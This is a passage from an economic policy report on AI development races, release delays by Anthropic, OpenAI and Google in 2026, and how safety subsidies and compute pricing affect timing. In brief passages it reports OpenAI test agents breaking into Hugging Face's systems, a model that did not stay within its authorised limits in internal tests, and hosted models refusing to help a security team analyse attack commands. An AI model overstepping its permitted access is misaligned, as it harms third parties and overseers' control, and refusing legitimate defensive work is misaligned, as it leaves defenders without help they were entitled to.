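Gan also considers what happens if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Qi finds nearly the opposite for open releases. The leader releases sooner if a slower firm might publish its system and weaken the leader's hold on customers. In Qi's case, only one firm publishes, and it publishes a finished system while the other is still trying to sell its own.

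### More rivals

In these models, companies usually release sooner when they have more competitors. In Qi's model, each additional firm reduces what a follower can expect, because the followers share the remaining 30 percent of the market. Adding a third firm moves the first release from 0.38 to about 0.17. Gan finds that two racing companies use 11 percent of their computing power for research and take about 28 months, while four use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months.

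The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result in a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a disaster becomes more likely.

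According to Gan, the three economists' result concerns a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry, whereas Gan's model gives each new company its own computing power. Gan's result also depends on how the model treats hazard. In the main version, the industry's total hazard stays the same when a company joins at the same research share. In another version, each company brings its own hazard, and competition has its strongest effect with three companies and a weaker effect with more. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, but each company may slow down.

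If these models are roughly right, a subsidy could bring releases forward without speeding up the firm that receives it. A subsidy that helped a new developer reach the frontier would give existing developers another rival, and they might release sooner even if the newcomer spent all of the money on safety.

### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that firms may keep racing when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) develops this idea and describes a "suicide region", where firms release a system even though they expect to lose by it.

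In Tan's model, a system is safe with probability $\pi$ and then has value $V$. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each of two players $D$. The player that releases first pays a cost $I$, and the other gets a share $S$ of the value if the system is safe. Their payoffs are

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The expected cost of disaster is the same in both, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once $V$ exceeds

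$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

which doesn't depend on $D$. Leading has a positive expected payoff only above a different threshold:

$$V_S = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.7, a disaster costs each player 120, releasing costs 10, and the follower gains nothing. Then $V_P$ is about 14 and $V_S$ about 66. If the system is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 11 and the follower 36, so each player would rather lead. Doubling the cost of disaster raises $V_S$ to 117 but leaves $V_P$ unchanged, which widens the range between them, where players release at an expected loss.

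Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have another reason to hurry. If a player believed the rival's system had only a 50 percent chance of being safe, following would mean an expected loss of 60, and the advantage of leading would grow from 25 to 49.

This conclusion depends on what the player thinks will happen if it holds back. Following always means the rival has released a system, and in the basic model that system is just as dangerous. If neither player released, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 11. Tan leaves this possibility out because the paper deals with a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to go ahead. The model also gives little information about how long a player would wait. Both thresholds come from a single comparison of payoffs and don't account for uncertainty about the system's future value, although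 Tan presents the model as a real-options model.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows a firm's restraint to influence its rival, which Fudenberg's earlier work on races did not. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they can keep earning money from what they have built. As in Gan's model, the stopping dates are development dates, not release dates.

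If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race can't go on forever once the danger is high enough. Once the hazard exceeds the percentage gain in profit, a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

Competition still leads firms to develop the technology further than they otherwise would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms' market shares depend on how advanced their technology is. With their illustrative numbers, the leading firm stops at a technology level between 1.9 and 3.5. If market shares didn't depend on technology, firms would stop at about 1.0.

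Slow detection makes the outcome worse because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If noticing takes too long, one possible outcome is that both firms rationally race until disaster strikes, although there may be others in which they stop. In the two economists' numerical example, the average lag would have to be about 15 times the expected time to disaster for the racing outcome to be possible. This suggests that even fairly poor monitoring might be enough to avoid it, provided each firm trusts the other to be rational.

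Without that trust, firms may not stop even when they can watch each other closely. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a firm's rival is the type that never stops. If each firm thinks this likely enough, both race until disaster. With an intermediate level of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

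The disagreement with Tan is therefore mainly about whether a firm can change what its rival does by holding back. The prospect of a shared disaster can deter both firms if each expects the other to respond, but it deters neither if the rival will go ahead regardless.

### People in a laboratory race

Real people may not respond to incentives as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants race in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Always choosing the unsafe option led to a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds,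 and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Neither hypothesis the two researchers had registered in advance held up. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60, and a separate measure of their risk attitude didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants reacted to each other. The estimated odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice, other things being equal.

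The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to the unsafe option. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates don't show the same pattern among participants who had just chosen the unsafe option. The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new participants.

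The experiment also had no group that worked without a rival, so it can't show how much competition itself increased unsafe choices. The setback affected only the person who took the risk, unlike the shared disasters in the models. But the experiment does provide some evidence that people match a rival's risky behaviour even when the risk to themselves is high. If executives do the same, one hurried release could lead to another, and a subsidy that persuaded one developer to wait might also make its rivals less likely to rush.

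### When waiting survives competition

Competition shortens the wait only if a developer gains more from releasing early than it might lose. In the example with two developers, the difference is small. Suppose a flawed release would damage the developer's reputation enough to raise its loss from 120 to 140. Releasing now would then be worth 28 if the rival also released and 63 if the rival tested, compared with 31.8 and 63.6 for testing first. Both developers would test even without a subsidy. Releasing before a rival is therefore less attractive when customers punish faulty products or switch easily to better ones.

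Shared danger can also restore the wait if developers can rely on each other to hold back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men because their answers fit the case in which a firm wants to stop only if its rival does.

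The models lead to different conclusions about whether one developer can start this process alone. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously. Gan is less hopeful. If one of the three companies cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of disaster then falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas a common rule would reduce it to 6 percent. If the prize were smaller, rivals might even respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

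Anthropic's experience suggests such commitments are fragile. Qi recounts that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that a company stopping on its own "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

A secure lead is a more dependable reason to wait, because it doesn't require anybody else's restraint. Suppose the rival in the example has nothing to sell yet, but has a 90 percent chance of catching up during the year and taking half of the market. Testing first would still be worth 35.0, slightly more than the 34 from releasing now. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when the lead probably won't last. Tan makes a similar point: if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to release, the leader can stop worrying that the rival will release first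 and base its decision on the system's merits.

The same monitoring could have the opposite effect later. A trailing developer would learn when the leader was about to release, and Tan suggests it might then rush out an unsafe system before it lost its chance.

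## What has delayed AI releases so far, and what delay costs

AI developers have postponed releases several times since 2019, and there were enough delays in 2026 to compare the theory with some real decisions. The comparison is rough because the developer is usually the main source for why it waited, and outsiders rarely know when the system would otherwise have come out.

### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the weights of the largest version because it feared misuse. It published smaller versions first, which let it see how people used them before it decided about the largest. It published the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement, according to the release records in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

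Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't launch it commercially until March 2023. The company has said it wanted to do more internal safety testing and avoid starting a dangerous race. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting. The timing fits the idea that a rival's release shortens the delay, but Anthropic may simply have finished its tests.

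### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at exploiting software flaws, in February 2026. Dario Amodei said the company didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, so the delay of roughly four months applied only to general availability.

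Like the developer in the earlier example that used its year of testing to repair flawed systems, Anthropic waited to build something as well as to learn something. Amodei also thinks that by waiting, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lead of several months should make waiting feasible, so the case fits the theory well.

However, Amodei wrote this while answering a critic, in a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Scarce computing power is another possible reason for the delay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, and computing was its largest expense, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). A company growing that fast may not have had enough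 chips in February to offer a new model to every customer, in which case part of the delay would have happened without any safety concern.

### OpenAI and Google in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After another incident in September, it said it would pause more of the work on its most capable models. These pauses delayed training, but OpenAI still began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, perhaps later than it had once planned.

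Unlike the pauses, OpenAI's decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, moved a release date. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the model's rollout over safety concerns from its own researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

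This case is the closest to the example of a developer that tests first, because the tests found a flaw and the developer didn't release. Legal caution may have contributed to that decision. After the July break-in, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and political trouble if a model it had sold to the public did something similar. That probably raised its own expected loss from a flawed release, which makes waiting more attractive even if the company cares no more than before about harm to others.

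Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model it announced on 30 September. The restriction is hard to interpret, because a developer might do the same if it were short of computing power or wanted large customers to try the product first. It also didn't mark a general slowdown at Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic's safety proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

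### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced what Anthropic was doing about it. The company had changed several dates, though headlines mostly mentioned a six-week delay. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* separates the training delay from the postponed launches and the limits on internal use, while Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest terms of a new 14-day wait.

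| What Anthropic postponed | For how long | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft of the weights, and better alignment |
| General release of some advanced models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | The models didn't yet meet its standards |
| Full internal deployment of one advanced model | While testing continued | More testing and monitoring |
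| Use of new frontier models to develop more capable successors | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Time for researchers to study each model |

Pretraining is the first stage of training and comes before internal deployment and every kind of release. Delaying it may not delay the release by the same amount. Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which could save time later. But Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that advance its models. This could postpone the release by more than six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by January.

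Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. Waiting before training makes sense if the main worry is theft, because the risk begins as soon as the weights exist, and a developer cannot take back weights once they have been stolen or published.

Under the 14-day wait, Anthropic's staff can use a new model for safety and security research as soon as the company judges it safe for internal use, but they cannot yet use it for research that aims to make the next generation more capable. If the company's usual tests take two weeks anyway, the rule may not delay anything. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

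Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry.

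Publicity may explain why Anthropic announced the delay better than it explains the delay itself. Anthropic's shares had started trading only 11 days before the essay. They rose 15.9 percent on the day it came out, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though it does make it unlikely that they thought a six-week delay would be ruinous.

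Public money isn't among the reported reasons for any of these delays. This is only weak evidence that it played no part, because a company explaining a delay has little reason to mention a grant or a tax credit. But if the developers did wait without payment, a subsidy for the same delays would have paid them for something they did anyway. It would have changed release dates only if it had made those delays longer or persuaded other companies to wait.

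### Pressure to keep moving

Anthropic has also loosened its rules on pausing. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced the earlier pause promise on 24 February 2026, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the best strategy in the models of competition for a firm that cares mostly about its own business.

Anthropic's behaviour since then fits the new rule only partly. It had the lead that the rule requires when it held Mythos back, but its position was weaker by the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and he concluded from the prospectus that it wouldn't slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway. One reason may be that it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*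 (2026), it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A model that assumes developers care only about profit could therefore underestimate how long Anthropic will wait.

The six-week delay is a larger concession than it appears. Amodei argues that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before.

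New models also earn most of the money. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In the investment formula, this means the cost of waiting, $\delta$, is high. But the figure overstates the revenue lost by missing a launch, because many customers who moved to a new model would presumably have kept paying for the old one.

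Anthropic's contracts for computing power seem to add to the pressure. It has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025, and a New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

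But Anthropic owes most of this money whether it releases a model in January or in March, so the contracts don't in themselves make an earlier release more profitable. They do make lost sales more costly. Once a company has rented the chips, serving another customer adds little to its costs, so nearly all the revenue it loses during a delay is lost profit. Large fixed payments could also force a company short of cash to release early, but Anthropic wasn't short of cash. Mowshowitz puts its holdings at $131 billion even before the share sale. A safety subsidy that simply gave the company more money would therefore be unlikely to change its schedule.

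### What governments have done without paying

Governments can influence when an AI system is released by testing it first. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements were voluntary, and the companies still had the final say on when to launch. Like subsidised testing, government tests could delay a launch or bring it forward.

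Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release. He doubts that more tests or audits would have much effect unless somebody can act on a bad result.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. An auditor's criticism might embarrass a company into waiting, and a board committee might ask for more tests, but neither would necessarily stop a launch that the company's leaders wanted.

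Amodei adds that the accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Mowshowitz says the companies haven't fully delivered that access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Better access would help with subsidies as well as safety, because an evaluator who had seen the planned training date in October could later have told a government whether a company had really moved it.

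Amodei's proposed law would give regulators the power they now lack to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If such a law also imposed his 60-to-90-day wait, any payment for waiting that long would go to a company that had to wait anyway.

### What a delay costs

Amodei's essay mentions "costly delays", but none of these companies appears to have published what a delay cost it. The calculation below uses reported figures for Anthropic's revenue to illustrate how large the cost could be.

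Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.29 billion a week. This is consistent with an earlier Reuters report of an annual rate above $65 billion, or $1.25 billion a week. A week's delay costs the company much less, because customers keep paying for its existing models and it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. The table shows the loss under three assumptions about how much revenue the new model would have added.

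| Increase in revenue from the new model | Revenue lost per week | Revenue lost in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $65 million | $0.4 billion |
| 20% | $258 million | $1.6 billion |
| 50% | $646 million | $3.9 billion |

The table assumes that a newer model replaces this one on the same date whether or not this one is delayed, so the company never recovers the lost weeks of sales. If the whole schedule slipped, every later model would also be late, and the company would lose some revenue each time.

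A delay can reduce profit by less than it reduces revenue. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If serving the new model cost the same share of revenue, a six-week delay in the middle case would reduce profit by about $0.7 billion. If the company had already rented the chips and couldn't use them for anything else, profit would fall by nearly the full $1.6 billion in lost revenue.

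A delay could also reduce the developer's lead. At the third-quarter rate, each percent of revenue that moves to a rival for a year costs Anthropic another $0.67 billion. Losing a little over 2 percent for a year would double the middle estimate. This part of the cost is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what rivals release in the meantime and how easily customers switch. Amodei seems to have had this part in mind when he said that holding back Mythos meant losing a lead.

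Existing safety grants are small compared with the cost of delay. In the middle case, the delay costs about $37 million a day, so the £27 million from the first round of the Alignment Project would pay for roughly one day. The largest single grant, £1 million, would pay for less than an hour.

A payment for waiting might not have to cover the whole loss. In the example with two developers, a payment of 6 was enough to change a decision about a system worth 100, because testing first was already nearly as profitable as releasing. The payment needed depends on how close a developer is to waiting without help. The developer knows this much better than the government does, and has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much it needs.

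### Who has to wait when one developer does?

Even an expensive delay may achieve little if the people it is meant to stop can get a similar system elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

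Mythos fits this pattern fairly well. In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models and four months after it made them generally available. The delay until June probably kept a rare capability from many people. A delay until December would have been less useful, since attackers could have turned to GLM-5.3 in the autumn.

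The same paper also calculates how likely early access is to give the chosen defenders a head start. In its model, they put protection in place at rate $\mu$, attackers find a substitute at rate $\lambda_S$, and the developer releases the weights to everyone after time $\tau$. The probability that a defender finishes before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

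With the paper's illustrative rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, four months of early access gives a defender about a 50 percent chance, and a full year gives 70 percent. If attackers instead need 5.5 months on average, the middle of the institute's range, the chances are 42 and 53 percent, so tripling early access adds only 11 percentage points. Doubling defenders' speed would help more, giving them a 63 percent chance with four months of access.

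These probabilities aren't estimates for Mythos. The gap between two models' release dates differs from the time an attacker needs to obtain a substitute and learn to use it. Anthropic also kept Mythos on its own servers behind safeguards, so making it generally available in June gave attackers less than publishing its weights would have.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a rival publishes its weights, both get the substitute on the same day, and what matters is who can run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A well-funded criminal group might be able to run it sooner than a small hospital could.

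Restrictions can also hinder defenders directly. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, and the models refused because the material looked dangerous. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. The team still recommended that developers keep safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted alternative for emergencies.

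A developer's commercial reasons for withholding its weights have little to do with these security effects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a company selling access through its own servers protects its subscription income and keeps its customers dependent by not publishing. A government that paid such a company to withhold its weights for another year would probably be paying for something the company would have done anyway. A company that publishes weights to attract outside developers or undercut a competitor's product gives up those benefits while it waits, so the same payment is more likely to change its release date.

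## Grants and tax relief that make safety work cheaper

Most existing safety subsidies make safety work cheaper without paying developers to delay release. The developer still chooses the release date, but the subsidy can affect it in three ways. First, money or computing power that the developer would have spent on safety becomes available for capability research, so the next system may arrive sooner. Second, tests may finish faster. This lets a developer that was going to test anyway release sooner, but it can also persuade a developer that wasn't going to test to do so, which may delay its release. Third, if safety research makes the technology less dangerous, developers may respond by advancing it faster.

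### Money and chips freed for other work

Suppose a developer buys 100 units of safety work a year at a price of 1 per unit, and a new tax credit refunds half the cost. The effect on the rest of the developer's budget depends on how much more safety work it buys at the lower price.

| Safety work after the credit | Developer's net bill | Money left for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 more |
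| 130 | 65 | 35 more |
| 200 | 100 | No change |
| 250 | 125 | 25 less |

In the first row, the whole credit is a windfall. The credit reduces spending on capability research only if the developer more than doubles its safety work.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a reason to expect a smaller response. The model has one company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that use it in their own products. The firms lose money when the model misbehaves, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice, and they can make this rarer by collecting data for safety training. The amount of safety data that a firm wants is proportional to

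$$\lambda^{-1/(1+\beta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of the data and $\beta$ measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows. Because $\beta$ is positive, halving the price always less than doubles the amount. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a firm that collects all its own data ends up with 59 percent more of it and a bill about a fifth lower.

Whether freed money speeds up a developer's work depends on what the developer is short of. Anthropic had ample cash in the autumn of 2026, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", for which demand has historically exceeded supply. If a government gave such a company chips for safety research, the company could move its own chips from safety to capability research, even if the government's chips ran only safety experiments.

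This effect is limited by how much safety work the developer was already doing. In Gan's model of three racing companies, each company uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety and 50 percent for capability research. If a government supplied the 5 percent and a company moved all its freed chips to capability research, development would end after about 17.5 months instead of 18, by Gan's formula. The company would gain only about two weeks, and less if it used some of the chips to serve customers.

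This calculation assumes that safety research doesn't improve capabilities. In practice, safety and capabilities research are hard to separate, as Arbel concedes for the safety credit.

### Cheaper tests and faster tests

A grant or tax credit for an optional test can delay a release. In the earlier example without rivals, a year of testing costs 40. Testing first is worth 23.6 to the developer and releasing now is worth 34, so the developer would skip the test. A 30 percent tax credit would reduce the cost to 28 and raise the value of testing first to 35.6, so the developer would test and release a year later.

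With a 20 percent credit, testing first would be worth only 31.6, so the developer would still skip the test and the government would pay nothing. If the test cost only 20 before any credit, the developer would run it without help, so any credit would be a windfall.

The effect is different if the developer can't release without the safety work, for example because the law or its customers require it. The cost of that work is then part of $I$, the investment cost in the threshold formula. If the threshold is twice the cost, a subsidy that cuts $I$ from 100 to 90 lowers the threshold from 200 to 180. A release worth 180 would then go ahead immediately instead of waiting for its value to rise 11 percent.

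Competition makes the price of a test less important than the time it takes. In the example with two developers, even a free test isn't attractive if it takes a year and costs the developer half of its market. Suppose instead that a grant pays for tools that do the same test in three months. For a developer without rivals, testing first is now worth

$$\frac{0.7 \times 100}{1.1^{0.25}} \approx 68.4,$$

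compared with 63.6 before, and the release moves forward by nine months.

For a developer whose rival releases immediately, the shorter wait also protects its sales. If a year's wait costs half of the market, three months might cost an eighth, and testing first is worth

$$\frac{0.7 \times 87.5}{1.1^{0.25}} \approx 59.8.$$

Releasing now is still worth 34, so the developer tests first and releases three months later than it would have without the grant. The same grant brings one developer's release forward and delays the other's.

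If both developers get the grant, neither has a reason to release early. A developer that released immediately while its rival tested would gain an eighth of the market, but its expected payoff would be 42.8, compared with 68.4 if both test. The table shows when both developers release for different test lengths, assuming that the market share a developer loses by waiting is proportional to the wait.

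| Length of the test | Release without a rival | Release with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 12 | Immediately, untested |
| 10 months | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 3 |

Shortening the test from twelve months to ten is enough to make both rivals use it, which delays their releases by ten months. Each further month cut from the test brings the releases forward by a month. A government therefore can't predict from the size of its grant alone whether releases will come earlier or later.

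Giving the grant to only one developer achieves less. The other developer still needs a year to test, and its expected payoff is 42.8 from releasing immediately but only 39.8 from testing first. It therefore releases its system untested, and the first untested system reaches the public on the same day as before.

A faster test may also miss more flaws. If the three-month version caught only half of the flawed systems, using it would still be worth 42.2 to a developer whose rival releases immediately. A developer without rivals would expect only 50.8 from the quick test and would do better with the thorough one. Quick, imperfect tests are therefore most useful for developers that would otherwise not test at all.

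### Cheaper computing power

A grant reserved for safety can have a similar effect to a general discount on computing power if the developer moves its own chips from safety to other work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, examines how a general discount, which isn't a safety subsidy in the sense used here, affects safety when developers compete.

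Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. The results are

$$p = BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = AX_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

A developer's chance of winning the contest equals its share of total performance. Its safety $s$ is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90 percent chance of no disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. A disaster harms every developer, whoever causes it.

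Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, $s$ changes by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the chance of no disaster starts at 90 percent. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91 percent. If $\theta$ is 1.5, it falls to about 88 percent, because the more powerful system adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

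The same condition applies even when developers can expand the two kinds of spending by different amounts. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when $\theta > \alpha/\beta$ and less likely when $\theta < \alpha/\beta$. Jensen and his colleagues checked this by calculating the outcome for many combinations of parameters, and they present it as a robust observation, not a theorem.

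Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier AI. The three researchers cite work by Bai and colleagues, who found that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger. They also suggest that $\theta$ could be low or even negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which few people would buy if it performed well but wasn't safe. $\theta$ might be high for a system that can find software flaws, since making it more capable also makes it more useful to attackers.

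A small discount on computing power for only one developer can do harm, because that developer improves its performance and its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. If the discount is so large that the rival can hardly compete, the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. The probability of a disaster approaches zero as the price this developer pays for computing power approaches zero.

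This second result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If the developer also wants a more powerful system for its own sake, it may keep spending on performance after its rival has fallen behind. The policy would also amount to paying for a near-monopoly. Current grants are far smaller than the policy would require. If modest subsidies work like a discount on all computing power, they fall in the range where a subsidy can do harm.

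The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In one set of calculations, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power. When $\theta$ is moderately high, subsidising only the more productive developer gives the safest outcome because it eases the competitive pressure on that developer. When $\theta$ is higher still, it is better to give no subsidy than any of those tested. When $\theta$ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to help the less productive one, since a larger gap between the two would push the less productive developer to neglect safety.

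In this model, helping the more cautious developer often makes the outcome less safe. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post from Jensen's series on the model, examines cases where one developer expects to lose more from a disaster. If the government has to charge one of them a higher price, the outcome is usually safer when the cautious developer pays it. The careless developer would respond to higher costs by giving up more safety, and it would take more risks if its cautious rival got a discount. Jensen isn't certain why this happens. One reason may be the assumption that a developer can cause a disaster even if it has no real chance of winning. In an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, such a developer drops out, and helping the cautious one looks more attractive.

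The model has a single round of spending, and its results don't include release dates. Better performance could mean either an earlier release or a more powerful system released on the same day. If it means an earlier release, a discount on safety work that led developers to spend more on performance would lead to earlier releases.

Jensen and his colleagues conclude in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that changing prices alone doesn't look like a promising way to improve safety. A later summary of their work, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three alternatives: a discount restricted to safety research, a subsidy for all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold, and a penalty for missing the threshold. All three improve safety more than a general discount does. The certified subsidy and the penalty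 can be much more effective and cost-effective than the restricted discount.

Certification helps because the developer qualifies only if it will meet the threshold after receiving the money. An earmarked discount controls how the developer spends the grant but not the rest of its budget, and it doesn't directly affect a rival's decision to take more risks.

### When the reward is speed

In the models so far, a developer gives up speed or performance when it chooses safety. A subsidy could remove that disadvantage by making safe developers faster, for instance through loaned engineers or shared knowledge.

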